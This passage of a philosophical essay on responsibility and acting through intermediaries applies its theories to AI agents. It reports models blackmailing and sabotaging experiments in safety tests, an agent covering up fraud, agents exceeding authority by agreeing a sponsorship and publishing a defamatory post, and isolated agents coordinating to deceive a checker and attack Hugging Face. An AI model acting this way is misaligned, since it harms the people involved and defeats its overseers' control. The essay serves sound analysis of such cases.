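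The excuse is awkward for consequentialists, who judge acts by their results. Kagan (2011) explains in *Do I Make a Difference?* that consequentialism condemns an act only when it makes a difference. Glover defended a consequentialist view, so he looked for differences the scientist had overlooked. By refusing, the scientist could do more useful research, make weapons work less respectable among his colleagues and avoid disgust at himself. Glover admitted that these reasons would not always be enough. A scientist with no influence, a large family and little chance of other work might do better to accept.

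Sometimes an act seems to make no difference only because its effects are small and spread out. Glover imagined a hundred bandits who each steal one villager's lunch of a hundred beans. A week later, each bandit instead takes one bean from every villager's bowl. No villager would notice the loss of a single bean, but all the lunches are gone. Glover concluded that each bandit does a hundredth of the harm. Pomona College's *Making No Difference* (2021) points out that this equals one villager's lunch. Glover did not apply this reasoning to elections, where a candidate either wins or loses. He thought a surplus vote doesn't affect who wins, although it may encourage others to vote for the party next time. Chockler and Halpern still give a surplus vote a positive score, because they count how close it came to being decisive.

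Some people would refuse the job whatever the results, on the principle that evil may come into the world but not through them. Glover doubted this principle. In an example he took from Bernard Williams, soldiers are about to shoot twenty prisoners but will free nineteen if a visitor shoots one himself. Glover thought we might admire a visitor who could not bring himself to shoot and still think he had chosen wrongly.

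This dispute is about whether to do something, and both sides agree on who would be doing it. A scientist who says that someone else would have developed the gas admits that he developed it. The excuse may still influence behaviour. *If not me, then who?* (Wu and Gerstenberg, 2024) cites an experiment by Falk and Szech in which more people were willing to have a mouse killed for money when trading in a market than when deciding individually.

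Wu and Gerstenberg's own experiments test how people assign credit. An imaginary village has four carpenters, four blacksmiths and two tailors, and it takes one of each to build a ship. If each person has an even chance of being free on a given day, the chance that nobody could have replaced the carpenter who helped is 1/8, because all three other carpenters would have to be busy. For the tailor, who has only one possible replacement, the chance is 1/2. Their model therefore predicts that people will hold the tailor more responsible for the ship, and it explained participants' judgements well in three experiments.

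The experiments covered only successes, so they don't show that people excuse a replaceable wrongdoer. The model also worked for physical objects that contributed to an outcome, which suggests people were judging how much a contribution mattered, since an object doesn't originate anything. Wu and Gerstenberg later disclosed in *Corrigendum to ‘If not me, then who?’* that they had not randomly assigned participants to scenarios with people or objects. This weakens any comparison between the two kinds of scenario, but not the evidence for the effect of the number of replacements, which varied from trial to trial.

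*Wins above replacement* proposes a model closer to distinctiveness, in which people compare what they expected an agent to do with what they expect after seeing it act, and blame the agent if their expectations have become worse. The surgeon who signs a liver would therefore receive a lot of blame, while a caller who reads out a script, as everyone expected, would receive little.

### Three ways to replace part of an AI system

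It is usually impossible to put a second person in exactly the situation of the first. With AI systems, testers can come much closer, and they can replace different things:

- Another instance: they run the same model again with the same instructions and history.
- Another model: they give the same instructions and tools to a different model.
- Another person: they keep the model and let someone else make the request in their own words.

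Suppose the script-writing sub-agent in the invoice case writes the false threat, and testers run 20 more instances. If 19 of them also write it, the original instance was easy to replace, whether or not we regard the copies as one agent. If only one does, the threat was largely a matter of chance.

Let us assume that 19 did. The testers now give Dana's request to 20 other models, and they give the original model requests from 20 other people with unpaid invoices. The results could point in several directions:

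| Other models that write the threat | Other people's requests that lead to it | Best explanation of the threat |
|---|---|---|
| 19 of 20 | 1 of 20 | Dana's request |
| 1 of 20 | 19 of 20 | The model |
| 1 of 20 | 1 of 20 | This request in combination with this model |
| 19 of 20 | 19 of 20 | Something that stayed the same, such as the orchestrator's instructions |

The more of the other models that write the threat, the less the choice of model explains it. Suppose Dana had told the system to do whatever it takes. If almost every model responded with a threat of arrest, her wording would need to change. If 10 of the 20 models did, her wording would still be risky, but the choice of model would matter too.

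A good explanation of an action may not identify who originated it. If 19 out of 20 building inspectors would accept a certain bribe, the size of the bribe explains why this inspector took it, but taking it was still his action. When AI models respond to a request in the same way, the explanation may be a shared fault rather than the request, because developers train their models on much of the same text.

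### Blackmail and sabotage across models

In 2025 Anthropic put 16 models from several developers through the same simulated scenarios, which amounts to replacing one model with another. Nolan (2025), in *Leading AI models show up to 96% blackmail rate*, describes the results. In the best-known scenario, a model with access to a fictional company's email learns that it is about to be replaced and that the person behind the decision is having an affair. It can then threaten to reveal the affair. Nolan gives the rates for five models:

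| Model | Developer | Blackmail rate |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | Anthropic | 96% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Google | 96% |
| GPT-4.1 | OpenAI | 80% |
| Grok 3 Beta | xAI | 80% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | DeepSeek | 79% |

According to The Decoder, the figure for Claude Opus 4 comes from a text-only version of the test, and nobody had prompted the model to act maliciously.

Blackmail would still have been very likely if any of the other four models had taken Claude's place. Anthropic's researchers inferred that the behaviour was not specific to one company's approach. But this case is not exactly like Dana's, because no instruction asked for blackmail or plainly invited it. The explanation for the models' behaviour must lie in the situation, in something they had in common, or in both.

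The situation was highly artificial. The researchers said they had deliberately limited the models' options and forced them to choose between failure and harm, whereas real deployments usually offer better alternatives. This makes the models' agreement less informative. Nearly everyone would leave a burning room by its only door, but they wouldn't necessarily take the same route through a city. In a more extreme scenario, most models were willing to cause an executive's death by cancelling an emergency alert, but Anthropic itself called that set-up extremely contrived.

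Those models are now old. Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, write that Anthropic has since reported substantial progress on the original blackmail tests. The researchers also created new scenarios, and the models differed sharply in one of them. In it, an AI agent at a fictional AI laboratory objects to an experiment, but the project's leader overrules it. The researchers ran this scenario 20 times with each of twelve models. Gemini 3.1 Pro secretly sabotaged the experiment in 11 of its 20 runs. Kimi K2.6 secretly interfered once, and the other ten models never did.

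Secret sabotage therefore looks distinctive of Gemini 3.1 Pro. But all twelve models interfered without permission at least twice, and they usually told the team about it. As with Jones and the mayor, whether another model would have done the same thing depends on how we describe the action, in this case as interfering or as interfering in secret. Secrecy seems worth including in the description, because it affects whether people can still exercise control.

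Lynch and colleagues warn against using the results to rank models. They were looking for misbehaviour and refined this scenario mainly against Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. If testers adjust a scenario until one model fails, that model will tend to stand out, even though another might have failed in a different scenario. Gemini 3.1 Pro also wrote in 12 of its 20 runs that it might be in a test, so it may behave differently elsewhere.

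Another of their scenarios shows how much instances of one model can differ. GPT-5.5 was working on the laptop of a company founder who had transferred $35,000 to himself and was hiding it from investors. In one run, it sent the investors a misleading figure and later removed the transfer from a spreadsheet. In another, it refused to send the figure. In a third, it sent the figure, found stronger evidence of fraud and then warned the investors. The model evidently doesn't explain the cover-up by itself. However, an AI auditor conducted each simulation and the conversations were not exact repeats, so the auditor may have caused part of the difference.

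### Importance, distinctiveness and origin

Suppose a ransom note has to cross a mountain pass in winter, and only one guide knows the way. He carries the sealed envelope without knowing what is in it. The demand would not have arrived without him, and nobody else could have delivered it, but it is still the kidnapper's demand. The guide is necessary and scarce without being the originator. Jones, by contrast, is the originator even though Black had made the mayor's death certain. Necessity and scarcity measure how important a party is to the outcome, which helps us decide how to prevent it. Stopping the guide would stop the note, while stopping one of a hundred available callers would achieve very little.

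Distinctiveness is closer to origination because it concerns what a party adds to its role and instructions. But an action can be someone's own without being unusual. In the zygote argument, Danny stole the wallet he found, even if most people would have kept it too. A distinctive contribution also doesn't have to be an action. A typewriter with a crooked "e" leaves a mark on a typed letter that no other typewriter would, but it doesn't write the letter.

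Distinctiveness is therefore best treated as evidence of where a feature of an action came from. If only one in twenty other models turns Dana's request into a false threat, the request alone did not determine that there would be one, so we have reason to look at the sub-agent and its training. From how easy the freelancer was to replace, we learn less about him than about whoever had the power to replace him. Some criminal lawyers even treat the replaceability of subordinates as a ground for their commander's guilt.

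## Acting through another agent

If a man moves a stone with a stick, he has moved the stone. If he pays a neighbour to move it, most people would say that the neighbour moved it, although the idea and the money were the man's. The man acts at a distance in both cases, because something or somebody else carries out the last step, but only the neighbour could have refused.

### The accordion effect

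In Feinberg's example of the accordion effect, Peter opens a door and startles Paul, who has a heart attack and dies. We can describe Peter's act by its result and say that he killed Paul.

In Davidson's version of the accordion effect, agents cause whatever their actions cause. Feinberg also required a verb that includes the result, as "kill" includes a death. If a driver runs a stop light and causes an accident, Feinberg would not count this as the accordion effect, because we can't say that the driver "accidented". Michael Bratman objected in 2006 that this made the effect depend artificially on vocabulary. Fockner (2013), in *What is the accordion effect?*, replies that Feinberg was using the accordion in reverse. Feinberg wanted to show that ordinary sentences about actions contain hidden causal claims, so he extracted "Peter caused Paul's death" from "Peter killed Paul". Nothing more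 can be extracted from "Peter caused Paul's death", because its causal claim is already explicit.

Fockner is probably right about Feinberg's purpose, but vocabulary still matters when a second person is involved. Causing someone to move his finger is not the same as moving his finger. Louis XIV built Versailles without laying a brick, but he did not paint its ceilings. Some philosophers think that a person also does not "kill" someone if the death comes about through a second person's intentional act. But Blomberg (2023), in *How to Be Morally Responsible for Another’s Free Intentional Action*, mentions Stalin, who arguably killed Trotsky even though Ramón Mercader wielded the ice axe. English verbs are too inconsistent to explain why another person's choice should make a difference.

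### A free, deliberate and informed act

H. L. A. Hart and Tony Honoré gave the best-known explanation in *Causation in the Law* (1959). They held that a second person's free, deliberate and informed act breaks the causal chain between the first person's act and the outcome. If a man drops a lit cigarette in bracken and a breeze spreads the fire to a forest, he caused the forest fire. But if the flames are dying down and a stranger deliberately pours petrol on them, the stranger caused it. The but-for test does not distinguish these cases, since in both cases the forest would have survived without the cigarette.

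According to the British lawyer Glanville Williams, whom Blomberg quotes, the second person breaks the chain only if he is old enough and of sound mind, knows exactly what he is doing, and is not under pressure that the first person created. He then replaces the first person as the one responsible.

The House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, applied this principle in 2007. Simon Kennedy had prepared a syringe of heroin and handed it to Marco Bosque, who injected himself and died. The judges quashed Kennedy's manslaughter conviction because Bosque was an adult who had freely chosen to inject the drug.

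Feinberg disagreed with Hart and Honoré, arguing that the more predictable a person's response is, the less it breaks the causal chain, even if the response is voluntary. If a shop puts up a sign offering free ice cream, the sign causes a queue, although everyone in the queue chose to join it. Blomberg adds that even asking for directions would be hard to make sense of if one person's act could not cause another's free response.

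These replies seem correct, so the principle is hard to defend as a claim about causation. It works better as a rule for choosing among several causes, by which we attribute the outcome to the last person who chose it knowingly and without pressure. This rule also explains most of the principle's exceptions, in which the intermediary lacks knowledge, maturity or an acceptable alternative.

### Innocent agents

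In 1840 an English court convicted Catherine Michael of murdering her baby. Michael wanted the baby dead, so she gave the baby's nurse a bottle of laudanum, a preparation of opium, and told her it was medicine. The nurse thought the baby didn't need any and left the bottle on the mantelpiece, where her own five-year-old son found it and gave the baby a fatal dose.

Criminal lawyers call people like the nurse and her son innocent agents, and treat whoever uses them as having committed the crime personally. The nurse would have been an innocent agent because Michael had deceived her, and the boy was one because he was too young to understand. The verdict stretches the idea, because Michael never planned to use the boy and her plan to use the nurse had already failed when he found the bottle. She wanted the baby's death and started the events that led to it, but she had little control over how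 it happened.

People who act under coercion usually know what they are doing. In December 2004 a gang in Northern Ireland took relatives of two bank officials hostage, and the officials then helped remove £26.5 million from their bank's vault in Belfast. We would naturally say that the gang robbed the bank, even though the officials handled the money deliberately. They could have refused, but no reasonable person would have expected them to.

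This exception has limits. English law does not accept coercion as a defence to murder, so a man coerced into killing a stranger to save his family is still guilty of murder. Legal responsibility therefore depends on more than how free the intermediary was.

German courts also recognise cases in which both the intermediary and the person behind him are guilty as perpetrators. In one, two people persuaded a gullible policeman that an evil being called the Cat King would kill millions unless he sacrificed a woman one of them was jealous of. The policeman stabbed the woman, who survived. In 1988 Germany's Federal Court of Justice held him guilty of attempted murder, because he could have realised that the killing would be wrong. It held that the two who deceived him were also perpetrators, not merely people who had encouraged him. German lawyers call someone in their position a "perpetrator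 behind the perpetrator".

### Telling the truth in order to kill

If someone who lies to a killer is responsible for the killing, someone who tells the killer the truth may be responsible too. Blomberg imagines that Stringer wants Mouzone dead. Stringer knows that Mouzone murdered someone Omar loved, and that Omar believes the death was an accident. Stringer tells Omar the truth, expecting an 80% chance that Mouzone will die as a result. Omar could resist his desire for revenge, but he freely decides to kill Mouzone and shoots him. In a second case, Stringer shoots Mouzone himself, again with an 80% chance of success.

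Blomberg knows of no legal system that would punish Stringer for the killing in the first case. He argues that Stringer is nevertheless morally responsible for it, and fully to blame, in both. His argument has three steps:

1. Stringer directly controls only his own decisions and bodily movements. In one case he moves his lips, in the other his finger, and what happens next is out of his hands.
2. If someone is responsible for a movement, he is also responsible for a result that he intended and foresaw, provided it came about in roughly the way he expected.
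3. Mouzone's death came about in the way Stringer expected in both cases, so he is responsible for it in both.

The argument assumes that people can be responsible for results that depend partly on luck. Anyone who thinks people are responsible only for what they directly control will reject the second step, but would also have to say that Stringer isn't responsible for Mouzone's death when he fires the gun.

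Omar is fully to blame too. Blomberg rejects the idea that blaming one person more means blaming the other less. He also compares the case with one in which Stringer lies to Omar and fabricates evidence against Mouzone. Many people would hold Stringer responsible for that killing. But Stringer can foresee Omar's reaction equally well in both cases, and telling the truth doesn't make his intention any better.

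Under Deery and Nahmias's strongest-link test, Omar's own decision would usually be the source of the killing, because his link to it is more dependable than Stringer's. Omar might, for example, see a police car outside Mouzone's house and go home. Blomberg answers with Mele's original version of the zygote argument, in which Diana is extremely intelligent but cannot adjust her plan to other circumstances. The slightest change would have ruined her plan, but she is still to blame for the result because she knew no such change would occur. Blomberg concludes that responsibility requires foresight, and that a dependable link matters mainly because it makes foresight easier.

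This is convincing about blame but less informative about who originated the killing. Blomberg allows that Stringer may not have killed Mouzone, and points out that "I didn't do it" is often, but not always, a valid excuse. Stringer originated a plan to have Mouzone killed, and Omar made his own decision to kill him. The argument doesn't require us to treat these as the same action, or to deny that Omar's was his own.

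### Commanders and replaceable subordinates

In 1962 West Germany's Federal Court of Justice convicted Bohdan Stashynsky, a Soviet agent who had killed two Ukrainian exiles in Munich with poison gas. It convicted him only as an accomplice, because it thought he had not wanted the killings as his own. The court considered the people in Moscow who had ordered the killings to be the perpetrators. The year before, a court in Jerusalem had tried Adolf Eichmann, who organised the deportation of millions of Jews but killed few people, if any, with his own hands.

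In 1963 the German criminal lawyer Claus Roxin proposed a theory on which both the person who carries out a crime and the superior who orders it can be perpetrators. He held that a perpetrator is someone who controls the crime. A person can control a crime committed by someone else through coercion, deception, or command of an organisation that will carry out the order whoever receives it. If one soldier refuses to shoot, another takes his place, so the commander doesn't need to coerce or deceive anyone. Roxin required that the organisation have a strict hierarchy, that it operate outside the law, and that its members be replaceable. He later added that the members must be much more willing to commit the crime than other people would be.

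Suppose each soldier has a 30% chance of refusing an order, regardless of what the others do. A commander with only one soldier has a 70% chance of getting the order carried out. If he can ask five in turn, the chance that all of them refuse is 0.3⁵, or about 0.2%, so his chance of success rises to about 99.8%, even though each soldier is as free to refuse as before. His chance is lower if one refusal makes others more likely, as in a mutiny.

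An Argentine court used the theory in 1985 against members of the military junta, and Germany's Federal Court of Justice used it in 1994 against East German leaders over shootings at the border. In 2009 a Peruvian court used it to convict former president Alberto Fujimori of killings by an army death squad.

The theory has also influenced the International Criminal Court. The court's statute covers anyone who commits a crime through another person, whether or not that person is criminally responsible. In 2008 its judges relied on Roxin when they sent Germain Katanga, a Congolese militia leader, to trial over an attack on the village of Bogoro. In 2014 the court convicted him only as an accessory, because the evidence did not show that his militia was an organisation of the required kind or that he controlled it in the required way. In 2021 the court convicted Dominic Ongwen, a commander in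 the Lord's Resistance Army in Uganda, of murders he committed through his soldiers at a camp in Lukodi.

Critics of Roxin object that the person who would carry out the crime often cannot be replaced in time. Suppose a guard at the Berlin Wall sees a man climbing over it and decides not to shoot. The East German government has thousands of other guards, but the man will be in the West before any of them arrives. Roxin's defenders can answer that the government controls what generally happens at the border, which is true, but the charge concerns the death of a particular man.

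Another objection is that Roxin wants the soldier to be free and the commander to control the crime. If the soldier is free enough to be guilty, he could have refused, so the commander seems only to have persuaded him. Some German lawyers would therefore convict the commander of instigating the crime, while Günther Jakobs would treat commander and soldier as committing it together. Roxin replies that the commander controls the outcome without controlling any particular soldier's will. The dispute is mostly about whose crime it was, and it has little effect on sentences in Germany because the law makes an instigator liable to the same punishment as a perpetrator.

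Judge Christine Van den Wyngaert of the International Criminal Court rejected the theory in 2012. She pointed out that the statute refers to committing a crime through another person, not through an organisation, and she thought the theory required too little personal influence over whoever carried out the crime.

*Authority-Based Accountability is Causally Extended Accountability* (Blomberg, 2024) discusses a different explanation by Saba Bazargan-Forward, in which a "deliberator" can be accountable for the wrongful purpose of what an "executor" does because of the authority relationship itself. Blomberg thinks that authority matters only because it lets the commander foresee that someone will obey. On his view, being able to replace soldiers matters for the same reason, and a commander with a single, utterly reliable soldier would be just as responsible as one with replaceable soldiers.

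Blomberg's explanation is simpler and avoids the problem of the border guard. But unlike Roxin's theory, it doesn't distinguish a commander from Stringer, who had no authority over Omar. Under Roxin's theory, they differ because the commander can order somebody else to act if one person refuses. That gives the commander a better claim to have originated the crime, even if Stringer is equally to blame.

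### Authorised proxies

Montana allows soldiers to marry by proxy. A stand-in says the soldier's vows. He knows what he is doing and can refuse, so he is neither an innocent agent nor a victim of coercion, yet only the soldier gets married.

In *Proxy Agency in Collective Action* (2014), the philosopher Kirk Ludwig explains how a company can act through a spokesperson. When she announces a new policy, her words count as the company's announcement because the people concerned accept that she has this role. By appointing her, the company both causes her to speak and helps to make her speech its announcement. A passer-by who used the same words wouldn't be making an announcement for the company. Other people also have to recognise the spokesperson's role, or the announcement won't have its effect.

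*Proxy Responsibility* (Garcia-Godinez, 2026) develops this into a general theory. A proxy action consists of two events: the principal authorises the proxy, and the proxy carries out the authorised action. The authorisation transfers a power that the principal already has, so someone who does not own a house cannot authorise an estate agent to sell it. The owner is the sale's author unless the estate agent exceeds the power she was given, in which case she is its author.

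Whether a proxy has acted within her authority can depend on how we describe what she did. Suppose a company tells its spokesperson to announce a policy but lets her choose the wording, and she insults its customers. Her speech counts as the company's action when described as announcing the policy, but it may be hers alone when described as insulting customers.

Garcia-Godinez separates blame from the duty to compensate for damage. If an owner and an estate agent knowingly sell a defective house, both are to blame because each intentionally contributed to the sale. The duty to compensate depends on who was the author. If the agent acted within her power, the owner has to compensate the buyer. If she exceeded it, she is liable herself, although the owner may also be liable for failing to supervise her.

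Garcia-Godinez contrasts this with vicarious responsibility, in which one party is held responsible for another's act without being its author. A dog's owner, for example, may have to pay for a bite. In an English case from 1893, a hotel manager bought cigars on credit although the owners had forbidden it, and the court made the owners pay the supplier. On Garcia-Godinez's theory, the manager was still the author of the purchase, because he had no power to make it on the owners' behalf.

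On this theory, nobody can kill by proxy, because nobody has a right to murder that they could transfer. Garcia-Godinez considers it loose language to say that a person who orders a murder kills by proxy. He compares a mafia boss who "authorises" a killing to a board-game player who authorises another to buy a country. Neither authorisation has any force outside the game.

This restriction makes sense for marriages and sales, which exist only because of rules, but it gives an odd result when a lawful action includes an unlawful part. Suppose the owner of a house tells her estate agent to hide the damp from buyers. She can't authorise fraud, so the agent seems to be the sole author of the concealment, even though it was the owner's idea. Garcia-Godinez can still blame them both. But the example suggests that authorship in his sense is a legal or social status, which the person who started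 the action does not always have.

### What one agent cannot see to

In *Facing the Future* (2001), Nuel Belnap, Michael Perloff and Ming Xu developed a logic of seeing to it that something happens. An agent sees to a result if her choice guarantees it and it was not bound to happen anyway. Two agents choose independently if every option of one is compatible with every option of the other. It follows that neither of two independent agents can see to it that the other sees to something.

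To prove this, let us suppose the opposite. By telling the truth, Stringer sees to it that Omar sees to it that Mouzone dies.

1. Stringer's choice guarantees what he sees to. So if he tells the truth, Omar sees to Mouzone's death, no matter which option Omar takes.
2. Omar chooses independently, so he can combine any of his options, including staying at home, with Stringer's telling the truth.
3. Whichever option Omar takes, he must then be seeing to the death by taking it. So each of his options guarantees the death, even staying at home.
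4. Mouzone therefore dies whatever Omar does.
5. But Omar can see to the death only if it was not bound to happen anyway. He therefore doesn't see to it, which contradicts what we supposed.

Omar chooses after Stringer has spoken. This doesn't affect the result, because every option Omar has at that point is compatible with what Stringer has already done.

The result sounds wrong at first, since parents see to it that their children tidy their rooms. But parents usually achieve something weaker. A father can see to it that his daughter either tidies her room or loses her pocket money, and leave the choice to her. Each exception to Hart and Honoré's principle similarly drops one of the assumptions behind the proof:

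- The child: there are no longer two agents who make choices of the relevant kind. The nurse's son handled the bottle, but he was too young to choose whether to poison a baby.
- The deceived adult: the intermediary does not choose whether the outcome will happen. If the nurse had given the baby the laudanum, she would have been choosing between medicine and no medicine. The logic takes no account of what people believe, so we have to add this ourselves.
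- The coerced adult: the choices are not independent. Strictly speaking, a threat leaves the option of refusing open, but we treat the option as closed because the price is too high.
- The replaceable subordinate: the commander does not need any particular soldier to see to the killing, only someone. Since all of the soldiers could refuse, he also has to settle for near certainty instead of a guarantee.
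- The authorised proxy: neither party has to guarantee the result alone. The owner and the estate agent see to the sale of the house together, and either of them could have prevented it.

Blomberg's argument also survives the proof, because it never required a guarantee. Stringer's words gave Mouzone an 80% chance of dying, and so did his shot in the other case. If a guarantee were necessary, he would not have seen to Mouzone's death by pulling the trigger either. Anyone who relaxes the requirement when Stringer uses a gun needs a separate reason to keep it when he acts through Omar.

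### The cost of a capable intermediary

The proof clarifies a conflict within the condition of acting at a distance. The more options an intermediary has, and the better he understands them, the less the principal's choice determines what happens and the weaker the principal's claim to have performed the action. A stick has no options. The five-year-old had some but did not understand them, the policeman misunderstood his, and Omar understood his fully. Stringer may be no less to blame than Catherine Michael, but it is harder to say that he did the killing.

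Yet people often need an intermediary because the intermediary can make decisions that they can't. In 1791 Count Franz von Walsegg secretly commissioned a requiem from Mozart, intending to pass it off as his own. The requiem would not have existed without Walsegg, and he was free to specify what kind of work he wanted. If he had dictated every note to a copyist, he would have been the composer, but he didn't know which notes to dictate. The law can treat a proxy's signature on a house purchase as the buyer's, but no such rule could make Walsegg the composer of music that Mozart wrote.

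## AI systems that direct tools, people and other software

In the invoice case, the AI system directed a search tool, a freelancer and its own sub-agents. The tool could only search, while the freelancer could refuse. The sub-agents could reason as well as the orchestrator if they ran on the same model. What a system must do to meet the four conditions therefore depends on what it directs:

| Condition | A person directs an AI system that uses tools | An AI system directs a person | An AI system directs other AI systems |
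|---|---|---|---|
| Initiation | The system chooses a step that the person did not ask for | The idea for what the person does comes from the system | One system gives the others a goal or method they were not about to adopt anyway |
| Control | The system can change or cancel what its tools do | It can influence the person, for example through pay or information, and finds out what he does | The others follow its assignments and stop when it tells them to |
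| Non-substitutability | Another system with the same request would have acted differently | Another system would not have asked this of him | The others would have done something else under a different coordinator |
| Acting at a distance | A tool carries out the last step | A person whom the system deceives, pressures or authorises carries it out | A system with less information or fewer options carries it out |

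An AI system that sends an email has acted through the mail software, because that software makes no choices. People are more likely to dispute whether the system was itself a tool of whoever gave it the task. It is harder for a system to act through a person. If the person understands what they are doing and is free to refuse, Hart and Honoré would normally treat the act as that person's own, unless they act as an authorised proxy.

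Two instances of one AI model tend to have the same ideas when they work on similar tasks, a complication that is rare among people. If one instance suggests something the other would have tried a minute later, the suggestion makes little difference, even though it came first.

### A sponsorship agreed overnight

Yao (2026), in *Acting with AI*, recounts a case that the *New York Times* reported in March 2026. Sebastian Heyneman asked an AI agent to get him a speaking slot at the World Economic Forum in Davos, or at least some meetings there. While he slept, the agent wrote to people connected with the event and negotiated with a Swiss businessman. By morning it had agreed that Heyneman would pay 24,000 Swiss francs, about 31,000 dollars, for a corporate sponsorship. When he said he couldn't pay, the organisers threatened to bar him from the event. He eventually paid nearly 4,000 euros to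 attend.

Heyneman started the attempt to get into Davos, but he did not ask for a sponsorship. The businessman may have proposed the sponsorship, so it was not necessarily the agent's idea. Even so, accepting an offer is a separate step from making one, and on this account the acceptance came from the agent.

In terms of the four powers, Heyneman could have specified a spending limit in his request. He could not redirect or stop the negotiation because he was asleep. In the morning he could still refuse to pay, which saved him most of the money, but the organisers still considered the agreement to be in force.

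The AI agent resembles an estate agent who exceeds her authority. Garcia-Godinez would treat the estate agent as the author of the sale and hold her liable. But an AI agent has no money and nobody can sue it, so the organisers turned to Heyneman. Their demand is poor evidence that he originated the agreement, since they had no one else to ask.

### Court cases that did not exist

In *Mata v. Avianca*, lawyers in New York filed a brief that cited judicial opinions ChatGPT had made up. In 2023 the court found that the lawyers had abandoned their role as gatekeepers by submitting the fake opinions and continuing to defend them after others questioned whether the opinions existed. Yao treats this as a chain in which a person follows an AI system, where the system decides on the content and the person decides whether and how to use it.

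"Follows" seems too strong, because ChatGPT was answering a request for legal authorities and did not tell the lawyers to file anything. In one sense it did originate the false content, since it produced the names and rulings and nobody had asked for fictitious ones. But the lawyers originated the filing, even though the false content misled them.

At first, the lawyers were like Catherine Michael's nurse, who believed that the bottle held medicine. But Michael wanted the baby dead, whereas nothing suggests that ChatGPT aimed to get false cases before a judge. Unlike the nurse, the lawyers also had a professional duty to check and an easy way to do it. Once they had reason to doubt the citations and defended them anyway, they could hardly count as innocent agents.

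A system that hires a freelancer and gives him a script, as in the invoice case, would have a much better claim to be acting through a person, because it would have chosen him, told him what to say and had its own use for the result.

### An attack on a software maintainer

Scott Shambaugh helps maintain Matplotlib, a code library for drawing charts. In February 2026 an AI agent submitted a small performance improvement, and he rejected it. *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* (Willison, 2026) describes how the agent replied with a link to a blog post it had written accusing Shambaugh of prejudice.

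The agent's operator later came forward anonymously. According to The Decoder's *The operator behind the AI agent that defamed an open-source developer*, he ran the agent on OpenClaw with its own accounts and switched between several models. OpenClaw is also the scaffold behind the agents on Moltbook. He called the project a "social experiment" to see whether an agent could contribute to open-source software without human help. The Decoder also reports that he denied commissioning the post or reading it before publication, and that he apologised to Shambaugh.

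The operator reportedly told the agent to find bugs, propose fixes, respond to activity on the code-sharing site GitHub and write a blog, and gave it few prompts after that. Those standing instructions cover a post about a rejected fix, but they don't determine that the post would attack anyone. The agent could have revised its code, asked Shambaugh why he rejected it or moved on to another project. If the operator's account is true, Shambaugh's rejection triggered the attack, but the agent chose it.

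It is less clear whether the agent chose a means or a goal. It may have been trying to get its code accepted through public pressure, which would serve the purpose its operator had given it. If it was trying to punish Shambaugh, it had acquired a purpose of its own.

Shambaugh, whom Slashdot quotes, thinks instead that the agent's "soul" document, a file setting out its character, was "primed for drama", and that the agent then researched, wrote and published the post by itself. If so, the attack arguably originated in part with whoever wrote that file, because a quarrelsome character would lead to quarrels with many maintainers. Testers could use the swap tests to check this, giving the same file and the same rejection to 20 other models, and giving the original model a more neutral file. They would first need to know which model was running, since the operator switched between models.

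Shambaugh estimated a 5% chance that a human was pretending to be the agent. That estimate doesn't cover the possibility that the operator suggested an attack and the agent wrote it. The operator's denial is weak evidence against this, because he had an obvious reason to deny it and nobody could question him by name.

The operator could presumably have shut the agent down at any time, but if he didn't read the post, he could have stopped its publication only by luck. Shambaugh believes that once the post attracted attention, the operator was too interested in the experiment to end it. If so, he was from then on like Frankfurt's driver, who could brake but is content with where the car is going.

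### How the Hugging Face attack began

In July 2026 OpenAI started tens of thousands of agents, each with a task, to measure how well its models could exploit security flaws. It meant to keep the agents isolated from one another, but about 1,200 of them found a way to exchange messages. About 700 of these went on to take part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reconstructs the events from about 1,300 transcripts and more than 70,000 messages and files. Two of the three researchers work for METR and the third for Redwood Research, organisations that study the risks of AI.

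The designers of the test estimated that 30–40% of the tasks were unintentionally impossible. One agent concluded that its task was impossible, noticed that other agents were using the same internal service, and left a message there asking for ideas. Three hours later, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages.

The agent that left the first message did not realise it had founded the message board. It wrote in its reasoning that many agents seemed to have discovered messaging at the same time. In Davidson's terms, asking for help and founding the board were the same event, but the agent intended only to ask for help.

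The founder started this particular board, but some board would very probably have appeared without the founder. Other agents had set up a different one about five hours earlier. OpenAI found that agents had been leaving each other notes in the same service since May, and had used it as a message board in June. Two agents also separately came up with one of the board's customs, private mailboxes, about five hours apart.

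When so many instances have the same idea, it makes sense to look for a common source. About 95% of the agents in the attack were instances of an internal research model. OpenAI had trained this model to be persistent and to work with other agents, and had done so while an earlier board was in use. Training therefore had a fairly reliable link to the behaviour, although OpenAI wanted the agents isolated. Wijk and colleagues did not examine how the behaviour arose in training. The 95% figure also doesn't show that the internal model was more inclined to attack than GPT-5.6 Sol, which accounted for the rest, because OpenAI may have run more instances of the internal model.

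### From a request for help to an attack

The agents on the board wanted to pass their tests even where the tasks were impossible. Within hours they had worked out how to produce the correct answers without solving the tasks. But they believed that an automated checker would read their transcripts and reject improperly obtained answers, so they set up large projects to deceive it and hoped that private data at Hugging Face would reveal how it worked. OpenAI was not running such a check, so the agents could have passed straight away.

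Several agents contributed to the attack, and no single one planned it. The founder of the board pointed out a restricted dataset at Hugging Face and asked whether anyone had access. A second agent found working credentials the next day and a way into the company's systems the day after. A third reproduced the method and shared it, a fourth called on others to join, and a fifth extended the access and began assigning work. Which agent initiated the attack depends on whether we count its start as the interest in Hugging Face, the first break-in or the mass participation.

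Of 533 agents that were already active on the board, more than 90% soon joined in. An AI classifier looked at the reasoning of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour and labelled their motives, with more than one allowed for each agent:

| Motive for joining | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the checker, or access to it | 97 |
| Solutions to tasks, or records of other agents' attempts | 89 |
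| Shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
| An assignment or a division of labour | 25 |
| Helping the other agents | 21 |

Wijk and colleagues had no time to check these labels carefully. If the labels are roughly right, three quarters of the agents joined without being assigned to, because they had learned of something that looked useful. Much like Feinberg's sign offering free ice cream, the announcement of the break-in predictably drew a crowd, but each agent had its own reason for coming.

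### Agents that gave orders to agents

Some agents directed others. About ten hours after the board began, an agent with the same task as the founder and a much larger budget took over the founder's notes and started handing out work. While it was active, it sent about 10% of all assignments on the board, and the recipients often passed parts on to others. Of 30 agents that Wijk and colleagues sampled at random, nine had received work from it, directly or indirectly. Because the sample was small, the true share could be anywhere from about 15% to 50%.

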